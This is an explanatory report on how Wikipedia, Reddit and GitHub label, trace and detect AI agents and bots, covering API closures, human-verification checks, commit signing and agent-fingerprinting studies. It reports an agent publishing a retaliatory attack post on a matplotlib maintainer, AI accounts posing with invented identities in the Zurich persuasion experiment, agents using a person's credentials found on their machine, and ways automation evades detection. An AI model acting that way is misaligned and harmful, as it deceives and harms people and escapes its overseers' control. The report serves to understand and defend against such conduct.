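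The rule depends on whether a model wrote the text rather than on how the text was submitted, so it applies equally to a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and to an agent that submits one. This makes it simpler to apply in one respect, because an editor who is sure that a model wrote a passage doesn't have to establish whether a person submitted it.

It is hard to be sure that a language model wrote a text. Quartz notes that the guideline warns reviewers against acting on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Reviewers should instead check the contributor's record and whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules. A new account has almost no record, so reviewers must rely mainly on the content. The guideline sets no specific penalties (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but Wikipedia can treat repeated misuse as disruptive editing and suspend or ban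 the person responsible.

Later measures also focus on the text. English Wikipedia has had a filter for possible AI-written text since December 2025, and in September 2026 it added an automated filter for citations that may have come from AI. That month it also began warning people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot into its visual editor, and the other language editions got the warning in October. The warning may stop a person who doesn't know the rule, but an agent that submits its edits through the API would not see it, because it never opens the visual editor.

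In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales says that AI isn't trustworthy enough to edit directly, but that agents could help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. The volunteers of each edition set editorial policy, so his opinion isn't a rule.

### Do the bot rules already cover agents?

Editors had been debating Wikipedia's protections against AI agents since mid-February, before anyone flagged TomWikiAssist, in a discussion titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" By the time The Wikipedian described it, more than 36 people had contributed over 140 comments. Some argued that Wikipedia's rule against bot-like editing already applied to agents, whatever the technology. Others replied that the rule was designed for bots that edit very fast or in great volume, whereas an agent can work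 at a person's pace and still do harm.

The policy's wording better supports the first group. It defines a bot by whether a human makes the decisions, regardless of speed. Any bot that edits pages needs approval for each task, apart from minor exceptions such as a few test edits or work on the operator's own user pages. An administrator may block an unapproved bot without further discussion, and Lebleu used this existing power against TomWikiAssist.

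The second group is right about detection. Speed and volume used to expose unapproved bots, because no person could make hundreds of similar edits in an hour. Under the policy, approved bots are customarily limited to twenty edits a minute. An agent that made one edit every ten minutes would be far below that limit, but would still make 144 edits a day if it never stopped. As Lebleu told Adair, an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". An operator could also spread the edits over several accounts, each with plausible working hours. One participant in the February discussion was willing to bet that anyone there could build an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected.

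A new rule for agents might help cooperative operators, who gain little from the existing process, but it would not make agents easier to find. A request must describe precisely what the bot will do, and an agent that picks its own topics has no fixed task to describe. With narrow exceptions, the policy also bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as spelling and grammar corrections. An unsupervised bot therefore has no realistic prospect of approval to write articles, and the group would almost certainly have turned Jacobs down if he had applied.

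Wikipedia may well want that result, as the March guideline suggests, but it means that an agent like TomWikiAssist cannot get the only official label for automated accounts, however honest its operator. The flag would also be a poor fit for such an agent. It hides edits from the volunteers who watch recent changes, which makes sense for a link-repairing bot that has passed a trial. Nobody can predict what an agent like TomWikiAssist will edit next, so patrollers would need a label that draws their attention to its edits.

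## Reddit's API tiers and App label

Since March 2026, Reddit has marked the bots it permits with the tag "[App]" to make automated accounts noticeable. Volunteer moderators run the site's more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits. Reddit has also been tightening its API terms since 2023 and plans to end all public access to the API. The closure affects the label because it determines which bots can still run where Reddit can identify them.

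### What an API tier tells Reddit

An API tier is a class of access to a platform's API with its own price, limits and conditions. An app connects under a client identity, the identifier it received at registration. Reddit can therefore count the app's requests, refuse those above the tier's rate limit, and cut the app off without suspending its users. If developers have to apply for access, Reddit can also compare what the app does with the purpose they declared.

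A declared purpose is only the developer's claim. Neither a client identity nor an access token shows whether the software behind a post is a scheduling tool or an AI agent.

### From free access to closure

Reddit's API was free until 2023, and outside developers had built several mobile apps on it. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of what the users of those apps did when the apps closed, dates the decision to charge to April 2023. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the main reason was that AI companies had been training language models on Reddit comments without paying. He saw no need to give the value of those comments "to some of the largest companies in the world for free", Fortune (2023) reported that month.

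Signal Census (2026), an anonymous site that covers web scraping, puts Reddit's free API limit at 100 queries a minute per client and paid access at about $0.24 per 1,000 calls. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Christian Selig, who developed the popular Reddit app Apollo, estimated the fees would cost him about $20 million a year. This better-known figure is consistent with the $0.24 price, at which $20 million would pay for about 83 billion calls a year, or 7 billion a month.

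The free tier was too small for an app like Apollo because all of an app's users share its limit of 100 queries a minute, or 144,000 a day. Apollo had about 50,000 paying subscribers, according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*, so each could have made fewer than three requests a day. Apollo and another popular app, Reddit Is Fun, announced they would close. Reddit kept access free for moderators' tools and bots.

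In late 2025 Reddit stopped letting developers create their own API keys and began requiring its approval for every app. Until then the free tier had mainly limited how much an app could do, but the approval requirement let Reddit reject an app because of its purpose. The accompanying Responsible Builder Policy requires all automated accounts to register and label themselves.

In August 2026 Reddit announced that third-party apps would have to move to its Developer Platform, Devvit. A bot on the public API runs on its developer's computer, and Reddit sees only the requests it sends. Reddit hosts Devvit apps itself, so it controls the software as well as the connection. In the announcement, Reddit promised to "continue to support limited public API access" and told developers that the change "honestly won't happen this year" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in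 March 2027*).

On 30 September Reddit replaced that promise with an end date. It would stop taking new requests for public API access after 31 October 2026, start removing access from unregistered apps on 12 January 2027, and end public access for everyone else in March 2027. Only partners with written agreements would be exempt. Rijo notes that news reports made the January step sound stricter than Reddit's post did. According to the post, access "starts to close" for apps and users that have neither registered nor responded to Reddit's outreach, so a developer who is still negotiating may keep access for a while.

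Small projects had little time to react. In *Reddit Closed Its API*, Lane (2026) describes trying to get an API key in the last week of October to run read-only searches of a few developer subreddits. Lane published the account the day before the deadline for new requests.

More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to the Developer Platform by the end of September, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). Registering only declares interest, so this figure doesn't show how many apps have moved, how many of them post anything, or what share of all the software using the API the registered apps represent. Reddit offered $1,000 to each eligible app that completed the move, from a fund of $1 million, which is enough for 1,000 apps, or about 7% of those registered. The offer also gives people a reason to register apps they had stopped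 maintaining.

### Who gets the App label

Huffman announced the label on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". It applies to accounts that use automation in ways Reddit allows. Biometric Update reports that these include apps built on the Developer Platform and "other non-violating automated accounts". Developers have to register accounts in the second group to get the label. *Reddit Is Cracking Down on Bots*, advice from the marketing agency Foundation to its clients, describes the label as mandatory and mentions a June deadline for registration.

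Reddit already labelled posts and comments by Developer Platform apps. From 31 March the label would also appear on account profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Huffman told users that anyone who sees the label is "interacting with a machine, not a person", Social Media Today reported.

Reddit has good grounds for labelling a Developer Platform app, because it runs the software. Its grounds are weaker for other accounts, which it labels based on registration or detected signs of automation. PPC Land (2026) describes a moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand in a browser. The script might get the account labelled, and readers would then think a machine wrote the comments. Huffman acknowledged this grey area and suggested that Reddit would try to separate fully automated accounts from those that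 a person meaningfully controls. X's "automated" label has the same weakness because it also covers a whole account.

Reddit's concern is whether there is a person behind the account. Like other channel labels, the App label doesn't indicate who wrote the text. Huffman declined to restrict AI-assisted writing across the site, calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Each subreddit can set a stricter rule, and some do.

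Reddit has not published a count of labelled accounts, so the label's coverage is unknown. Closing the public API should raise coverage among bots that follow the rules, because most of them will have to run on the Developer Platform, where apps carry the label automatically. It will not raise coverage among bots whose operators never register.

### Asking an account to show that a person is present

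Reddit responds to unregistered bots by challenging accounts that behave like software. According to Biometric Update, posting speed is one of the signs that can prompt a check. PPC Land notes that suspect accounts may include "web agents", programs that navigate Reddit's site without being registered as apps. Huffman said such checks would be rare and wouldn't affect most users. Reddit may restrict an account that fails a check.

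Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that the first checks use passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key, and its owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Using one normally requires a physical action, so a person is probably there. But it doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, so somebody with twenty accounts could pass the check for all of them.

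Reddit is also considering World ID, a personhood credential that uses a biometric scan to show that its holder is a unique person without giving the platform a name. Huffman favours this kind of check over government ID checks, which he called the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option. He said Reddit would use ID checks only where the law requires them, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. Outside companies would do the checking, and Reddit would not receive the identity information.

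All of these methods test for a person at one moment, so someone can pass the check and then hand the account back to an agent. The check doesn't establish that the person wrote the comments that follow. It can still add a lot of work for large operations, because a program that runs 500 accounts needs somebody to respond whenever Reddit challenges one of them. It adds very little for an operator with a single account.

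In September 2026 Reddit announced that it would stop recommending posts and comments from accounts it had asked to verify a human or register their automation, until they did one or the other. Releasebot, a site that reprints companies' product announcements, carries the notice in its *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). The penalty gives operators a reason to accept the label, because a registered bot can still be recommended. However, it applies only once Reddit has become suspicious of an account, and it initially covers a limited set of accounts.

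### What 100,000 removals a day measure

In the March post, Huffman also reported that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for spam and other harmful automation, often before any user sees their content. PPC Land first presented the removals as part of a crackdown, then corrected its article to say they were long-standing.

The figure measures how many accounts Reddit removes, not how many bots remain. It could rise because Reddit has become better at finding bots or because spammers are creating more of them. A spammer who opens a new account each time Reddit closes one can be counted many times in a week. Reddit also didn't say how many of the accounts were AI agents, how many had used the API, or how many belonged to people it had mistaken for bots.

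Figures that Reddit published in July, also reprinted by Releasebot, are more informative because they concern what users saw. Reddit estimated that users' exposure to spam was about 20% lower in January to March 2026 than in the previous three months, and credited better automated detection. The estimate can include only spam that Reddit eventually recognised. The label can't have contributed much to the fall, since it didn't reach account profiles until 31 March.

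### The University of Zurich experiment

An experiment on r/changemyview shows how undisclosed AI accounts fared before Reddit had the label. Members of this subreddit post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The subreddit prohibits undisclosed AI-generated comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to these posts using language models to test how persuasive AI arguments are when readers don't know their source. Their accounts posted 1,783 comments. Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first read the poster's history and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so the reply could be tailored to them. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

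Several accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers told the moderators that they had not written any of the comments but had reviewed each one for harmful content. The accounts were thus closer to Wikipedia's semi-automated tools than to an autonomous agent. They carried no label, and other members would have seen no difference between comments posted through the API and those posted through a browser.

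A draft of the study reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison favors the models because the human baseline included hurried replies from people who weren't trying very hard, and because human commenters who stick to the truth can't invent a relevant trauma. More relevant to labels, the draft also reported that no member of the subreddit raised the concern during the months of the experiment that AI might have written the accounts' comments.

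The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025, as their plan required. The moderators told the community on 26 April, listing 13 accounts and adding that Reddit had already removed some others. Reddit's systems had therefore caught part of the operation, but the moderators learned who ran it only from the researchers' message.

Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers and promised better detection of inauthentic accounts. After the moderators complained to the university, it warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. An anonymous influence campaign with the same accounts would have lost the accounts but avoided the other consequences, which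 were possible because the operator was an institution that had identified itself.

The 2026 measures would probably have made little difference to the researchers. They had a reason not to register their accounts, because a label would have spoiled the experiment. A person was reviewing the comments, so someone could have passed a passkey check. The accounts together posted 1,783 comments over about four months, or roughly 15 a day, so their posting speed would not have exposed them. The false identities and undisclosed AI text broke rules, but Reddit could not have discovered either from the interaction channel.

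### Spam, scraping and the sale of data

Reddit presents the API closure as a defence against scraping, which means reading the site in bulk, and against automated abuse such as spam and fake comments, which involves posting to it. A closed API can hinder both. Reddit's decision to end RSS feeds on 13 November 2026 affects only reading, because software can use the feeds to check a page for new items but not to post. Ending them may make it harder for a bot to find posts to answer, but it doesn't stop the bot from answering them.

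Reddit also sells access to its content, including through a licensing partnership with OpenAI since May 2024, and free bulk access undercuts such deals. Huffman told Axios in October 2026 that a related change was meant to improve the user experience, strengthen the advertising business and stop bots from scraping proprietary data. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, replies that "two of those three reasons seem believable" and attributes the restrictions to pressure from shareholders.

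But licensing is a small part of Reddit's income. According to PPC Land, Reddit's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $726 million, of which $690 million came from advertising. That leaves $36 million, or 5%, for everything else, including data licences. Reddit therefore has commercial reasons to support the label and remove spam, because advertisers want to reach people and data buyers want human opinions without bot content mixed in. Its commercial interests conflict with the public interest mainly over who may read the site in bulk.

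The claim of abuse has some independent support. Open RSS, an organisation that promotes feeds, criticises the restrictions, but its *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* concedes that badly behaved feed readers and bots are a real problem. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted in Tsai's *Reddit to Remove RSS* (2026), asks why Reddit didn't impose stricter limits instead of closing the feeds, since it was already restricting how often software could fetch them. The commercial exemptions make his question harder to dismiss. Feedly, a feed reader that gets Reddit posts through the API, expects its access to continue.

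### Costs to moderators, researchers and anonymous users

Much of the burden falls on moderators, although Reddit has tried to protect them. Reddit kept their API access free in 2023, but Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, told Fortune at the time that many also relied on outside apps and data archives. Now they have to move their bots to the Developer Platform, and Rijo asks whether it can accommodate years of moderation code written in Python. For moderators who used RSS for alerts, Reddit recommends an app that sends the alerts to Discord or Slack. One moderator replied that RSS was the only way they found out about new posts in some subreddits. Although the change is meant to reduce abuse, a community whose bot stops working in January may get more spam.

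Researchers' access to Reddit's data had already narrowed. Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that researchers and moderators used, depended on open access. In August 2024 Lofgren (2024), then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Huffman to ask about researchers' access to the data. Academic projects now need a place on the Developer Platform or an agreement with Reddit. The company will therefore have more influence over who can check its figures on bots. X similarly made outside study harder when it removed the source field from its API.

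The human checks mainly worry people who use Reddit anonymously. A person whom Reddit mistakes for a bot has to prove they are human or risk restriction. Several users told Huffman they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. One said she lost her Instagram account after being mistaken for a bot and couldn't recover it even after sending video of herself. Reddit also plans to treat comments that accuse an account of being a bot as a signal, which people could abuse by accusing someone whose views they dislike. Huffman's original post described no specific safeguard against that.

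### Does closing the API push bots into browsers?

A bot that loses API access can still post through the website, where it would be as hard to tell from a person as the agent in Ana's browser. If many operators switched to the website, the API closure would reduce the automation that Reddit can identify but leave the total amount of automation much the same.

Postpone is the clearest documented case of a company moving away from the API, though it switched to manual posting rather than browser automation. It used to publish its customers' scheduled posts through the API, but reports that over 18 months Reddit increasingly removed such posts, reduced their reach or restricted the accounts. Postpone now notifies the customer at the scheduled time, and the customer publishes the post in Reddit's own app, which takes about 20 seconds. Postpone's account calls for some caution because the company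 is also promoting its new method as the safe choice. Still, the case shows that restricting one channel can change how a legitimate business operates. The posts no longer reach Reddit under Postpone's client identity, but a person now has to publish each one, which is roughly what Reddit wanted.

Scrapers were using the website well before the closure. In July 2026 Reddit described logged-out visits to Old Reddit, the site's simpler classic design, as a significant source of abusive scraping and automated traffic, and began requiring a login there. Signal Census claims that three years of restrictions have driven out most hobbyists and left fewer, better-funded scrapers with higher costs. If so, closing off cheap access drives out some operators as well as diverting others. But Signal Census is anonymous, and its claim is about people who collect data, who may respond differently from people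 who post.

There is no comparable evidence for posting. To provide it, Reddit would have to publish how many of the automated accounts it catches use the API and how many use the website, before and after the change. The public API remains open to registered apps until March 2027, so most of any displacement has yet to happen, though operators who want to stay hidden have little reason to wait for the deadline.

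## GitHub's app identities and commit credits

Reddit is moving bots into a single channel that it controls, while GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting code, leaves several open to them. An agent can contribute to a project under its own name or its operator's. The name other people see depends mostly on how the operator set up the agent.

Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Programmers change the files by making commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message describing them. It also lists an author, who wrote the changes, and a committer, who recorded them. These are usually the same person. Git, the program that makes commits, runs on the programmer's own computer, so a commit reaches GitHub only when someone uploads ("pushes") it. People without permission to change a project directly can propose their commits in a pull request,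 which the project's maintainers read and either merge into the project or close.

GitHub therefore has two kinds of evidence about where a change came from. The names in a commit are self-declared, because Git accepts whatever the user enters. The account that pushed the commit or opened the pull request is platform-recorded, because GitHub checks the account's credentials first. The names and the account can identify different parties.

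### Four ways an agent can appear

Suppose Ana helps maintain the code of the local news site and asks an agent to repair a broken menu. If she sets the agent up as a GitHub App, GitHub's version of a registered app, it gets its own bot account with a name ending in "[bot]". The App uses a private key to request an access token that expires after an hour, and whatever it does with that token appears under the bot's name. The token works only in the repositories that the installer chose and only for actions that the App has permission to take. GitHub explains that an App can, for example, manage issues (bug reports and requests) without being able to read the code. Nobody can log in as the bot, because it has no password.

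The developer chooses the App's name, and GitHub confirms that the App's credentials were used for the action. The project's owner can uninstall the App or remove its access to individual repositories. A stolen token works for an hour at most, but someone who steals the private key can keep requesting new tokens. An App can also act on behalf of a person who grants it a user token. GitHub then attributes the action to that person, so using an App doesn't guarantee a "[bot]" label.

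The label doesn't identify a model or a vendor either. *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub*, a guide by the developer emlautarom1, describes a setup that takes about 25 minutes and gives any coding agent a bot identity. The App's name is the developer's username followed by "agent", so readers can guess who is responsible. The developer's agents use this identity at work to create issues, comment and submit pull requests, but they can't do destructive things that the developer's own account could, such as deleting issues. The guide warns that an agent may try to use the person's credentials if it finds them on the same computer. The agent's actions would then lack the label, even though the operator hadn't decided to hide anything.

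Ana could instead open a machine account, an ordinary personal account set aside for software. GitHub prohibits bots from registering accounts, but under its terms of April 2026 a human may create a machine account by accepting the terms on its behalf and supplying a valid email address. The account may only perform automated tasks, and each person may have one free machine account besides a free personal one. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does.

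GitHub reserves its bot accounts for Apps, so other users learn that software runs a machine account only if its owner says so in the account's name or profile. GitHub does record which account acted. Poehnelt's *Agent Identity for Git Commits* recommends a machine account for people who run several agents. The account gets its own key and access to selected repositories, and the project can apply stricter review rules to its pull requests. If something goes wrong, the owner can delete the key, a maintainer can remove the account from the project, and GitHub can close the account.

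Many operators do neither of these things. According to Poehnelt, agents that run Git on a person's computer use that person's identity by default. The commit repairing the menu then has Ana's name on it and comes from her account, much as a comment does when an agent types it in her browser. A token she grants an OAuth app has the same effect, since GitHub treats the app as Ana. Within broad categories, the token gives access to all the repositories she can reach, and GitHub notes that it doesn't expire until she revokes it. Revoking it stops the agent without affecting her account, provided she gave the agent its own token. If she let it use her own credentials, she has to replace those as well.

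The remaining option is a credit in the commit message. If a programmer ends the message with a line that begins "Co-authored-by" and gives a person's name and email address, GitHub credits that person as a co-author. GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors* presents this as a way to share credit among collaborators. Some coding agents use it to disclose their involvement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commits under the developer's account and adds a line naming Claude as co-author.

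Whoever writes the commit message supplies the commit credit, and can leave it out or name somebody who had no part in the work. The credit isn't backed by a credential, so there is nothing to revoke. But unlike labels that cover a whole account, such as X's "automated" label, it can distinguish a commit Ana writes herself from one her agent writes.

### What a signature adds to a name

Git lets users set the author and committer of a change, which makes it hard for others to be confident about who made it, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. In safnet's *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer demonstrated the problem by making a commit that appeared to come from Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. The commit lacked a green "Verified" badge, which the post identifies as one visible clue that it was false.

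The badge means that the committer signed the commit with a secret key and that GitHub verified the signature. An impostor can copy the name of a person or a bot but can't produce the signature without the key. However, readers have to notice that the badge is missing, because by default GitHub displays nothing beside an unsigned commit. NetFoundry's *Why we verify GitHub commits* points out that an unsigned commit with a false author therefore looks the same as an honest one. Users can turn on "vigilant mode", which marks unsigned commits in their name as unverified, but it protects only the people who turn it on.

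A missing badge can also have an innocent explanation, so a maintainer who treated every unsigned commit as suspect would suspect a lot of honest work. For example, GitHub's "rebase and merge" option for pull requests creates modified copies of the original commits. GitHub can't sign these copies for the contributor because it doesn't have the contributor's secret key, so they enter the project's history without verification (GitHub's *About commit signature verification*).

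Maintainers can require signed commits only if the contributors they want can sign them. GitHub's Justin Hutchings announced years ago that commit signing was on by default for all bots. Yet in June 2025 the developer at safnet found no way to make Copilot's agent sign its commits, and had to turn off the repository's signature requirement to accept its pull request. At the time, projects that wanted to use the agent had to give up their main protection against people impersonating it.

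Like other signed labels, the badge depends on who can use the key. If Ana's computer signs her commits automatically, an agent working on it can make commits with her name and a "Verified" badge.

### Copilot's commits

The fullest label on GitHub belongs to Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in the background on GitHub's servers. Every commit it makes names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as a co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has also included a permanent link to the agent's session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. GitHub suggests that reviewers use the log to understand why Copilot made a change, and that companies use it in audits.

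If Ana assigns the broken menu to Copilot, the commit identifies both Copilot and Ana. It provides some evidence that Ana asked for the work, but doesn't show that she read the code before it went into the pull request. A reviewer can compare the change with the session log of what the agent did to produce it, and may be able to see where the agent strayed from the task.

GitHub can offer this link because it runs both the platform and the agent. When different companies run them, someone has to match the platform's records to the vendor's logs, as investigators did with OpenAI's agents on public wikis in 2026. A vendor whose agent runs on a developer's laptop could add a similar link to the agent's commits, but it would need to log the session and let outsiders read the log.

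The names and the link are still text in a commit, and a forger could copy all of them. A careful reviewer could catch this by following the link and finding that it leads to the record of some other piece of work. The label also covers only one product, Copilot coding agent, which requires a paid plan and, in companies, has to be enabled by an administrator. A developer who doesn't want the label can use a different agent.

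### The false Dependabot commits of July 2023

Attackers have exploited developers' trust in a bot's name. GitHub's Dependabot automatically opens pull requests to update the outside software a project uses, and many developers don't check its changes. Between 8 and 11 July 2023, attackers added malicious commits under Dependabot's name to hundreds of public and private repositories, most of them belonging to Indonesian users. Checkmarx, the security firm that discovered the campaign, described it in *Surprise*.

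The commits had the message "fix" and appeared to come from "dependabot[bot]". Some added an automated task that sent the repository's stored secrets to the attackers whenever anyone pushed new code. The attackers also added a line to the project's JavaScript files so that a website built from them would send the attackers the passwords visitors typed into its forms.

The attackers had stolen developers' personal access tokens rather than taken control of Dependabot. These tokens work without the second login step that GitHub requires of people. GitHub therefore accepted each upload as coming from the victim, even though the commit was labeled as Dependabot's. Uninstalling Dependabot would not have helped a victim, who needed to revoke the stolen token.

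GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* (2023) confirmed the technique that August without naming the campaign. It reported that attackers with stolen tokens had sometimes set the username on a commit to "dependabot[bot]" to trick users into trusting it. CNCF's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software projects, describes maintainers merging the commits, but also mentions that the attackers pushed them directly with the stolen tokens. Checkmarx's evidence supports the direct route, so in many cases nobody may have reviewed the code. The false name would then have served mainly to reassure anyone who later checked the project's history.

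Checking for a signature could have exposed the impostor, since Dependabot can sign its commits and the attackers didn't have its key. Checkmarx noticed the commits on 24 July, about two weeks after the attack, and worked out what had happened with help from victims. One of them let the firm review his access logs in September. GitHub kept a log of token use but showed it only to enterprise customers, so most people couldn't find out whether somebody else was using their token.

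### The matplotlib dispute

In the Dependabot case, actions under a bot's name used a person's credentials. In February 2026, an agent caused trouble through an ordinary account that was fairly open about being run by software. The account, "crabby-rathbun", opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. It proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request.

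Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and noticed a string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, an allusion to the agent software OpenClaw. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and also had a website. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, reports that Shambaugh referred to the website when he explained why the pull request was closed.

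Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's interview with Shambaugh, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, attributes this rule to GitHub, but the rule was the project's own, and GitHub's terms permit machine accounts. Shambaugh also wanted the issue to give a beginner something to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent fixing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

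The agent replied to the closure with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and its accusation of gatekeeping. Shambaugh responded with several posts on his blog. In the second, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints, he complained that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the agent.

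The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces part of the operator's account, which describes the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and worked on an isolated virtual machine. It found projects, submitted code and answered comments through GitHub's command-line tool. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words and usually told it to reply to comments without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

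How much the agent did on its own is uncertain. Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub's public data, and The Shamblog reports that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The account published the attack eight hours in. Few people could keep that up, so the record is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't show what the operator privately told the software. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. 404 Media was more sceptical of such agents in general, noting that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

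An official bot label would have made little difference here, because Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent when he closed the pull request. He couldn't find out who ran it. GitHub's terms make the owner of a machine account responsible for it, but the only personal detail they require for a free account is a valid email address, which is not public. A GitHub App might not have helped either, since the account that owns the App can also be anonymous. The operator had also switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which would have made the agent harder to trace through a vendor's logs.

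Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. Earlier, before anyone had claimed the agent, he had called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing them to their owners. Operators would be liable, and platforms would have to enforce the rules. His case supports tracing owners more strongly than it supports labelling agents.

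### Recognising agents by their habits

When an agent works under a person's account and leaves no credit, maintainers can judge only by the contribution. Two 2026 studies by Taher Ghaleb, a computer scientist at Trent University in Canada, tested how much a contribution reveals. Both covered 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents, taken from AIDev, a collection of pull requests from public GitHub projects. OpenAI Codex accounted for 21,793 of them and Claude Code for only 458.

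In the January study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) described each pull request with 53 measurements, then dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. The remaining 41 included the length of the description, number of files changed, density of comments in the code and hour of submission. He trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on four-fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the remaining fifth. He repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing.

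The result was an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the pull requests attributed to an agent that really are that agent's, and recall is the share of the agent's pull requests that the classifier finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

so the score is high only if both measures are. For Claude Code, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.57, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The classifier was usually right when it named Claude Code, but it missed 43% of Claude Code's work, most often mistaking it for that of another agent called Devin.

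The 97.2% is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. It mostly reflects Codex, on which the classifier scored 0.99. The unweighted average of the five agents' scores (macro F1) is about 0.89. The classifier also had no human category, so it would have attributed a person's pull request to one of the five agents. The paper presents its results as a way to detect agents behind human accounts, but leaves testing that claim to future work.

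The August study also found a problem with the most important measurement in the January paper, which was how often an agent's commit messages ran to more than one line. Agents add lines to a message when they disclose themselves. In the raw data, 84% of Devin's commit messages and 55% of Copilot's had several lines, but without the disclosures the figures fell to 28% and 2%. A classifier can thus appear to recognise an agent's writing style when it is partly counting the lines in which the agent discloses itself. The January paper had also described Codex's messages as unusually detailed, but the August study found that they were short, with a median of 35 characters. Message length helped to identify Codex because its messages were so short.

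In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) therefore removed self-disclosure before measuring anything. He deleted credit lines such as "Co-authored-by", then links and templates specific to particular tools, and finally any remaining mention of an agent's name. The resulting system, also called AgenTag, uses a pull request's title, description, commit messages, and code, along with the 41 measurements. It converts the text and code into lists of numbers that act as positions in a space, with similar items close together. Training then moves pull requests by the same agent closer together and those by different agents further apart.

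AgenTag attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest. If none is near enough, it can report an unknown agent, which the January classifier could not do. Operators can also add a new agent from ten examples without retraining the system.

AgenTag achieved a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84. The macro score is lower because AgenTag did worse on the rarer agents, scoring 0.78 on Cursor and 0.56 on Claude Code. Nearly all the useful information came from how the agents described their changes. A version that used only the code did much worse than one that used only the text, and adding the code to everything else didn't help. Some habits are easy to see without a classifier, such as Copilot starting 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

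To measure how much the disclosures affected the scores, Ghaleb put them back and compared the results. This test used only the text of the pull requests and commit messages.

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 without disclosures | F1 with disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.739 | 0.832 |
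| Claude Code | 458 | 0.446 | 0.717 |
| Weighted average | 33,580 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Macro average | | 0.803 | 0.894 |

Deleting the disclosures barely affects the identification of Codex and Copilot, which have distinctive habits, but makes Claude Code hard to recognise. Claude Code's higher score with the disclosures left in is somewhat circular, because AIDev could identify its pull requests only by the credit line. All 458 therefore have that line, and any pull request from which a developer had removed it would have been left out of the Claude Code group.

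### Agent work in data labelled human

Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could distinguish agents' pull requests from 6,618 that AIDev labels as human. On equal numbers of each, it reached an F1 of 0.89 using all its information and 0.85 using only the title and description. Differences between projects could have contributed to these scores, because the human examples came from more popular repositories. To check, Ghaleb used only repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests, and tested AgenTag on ones it had not seen in training. Using only the title and description, it still scored 0.81.

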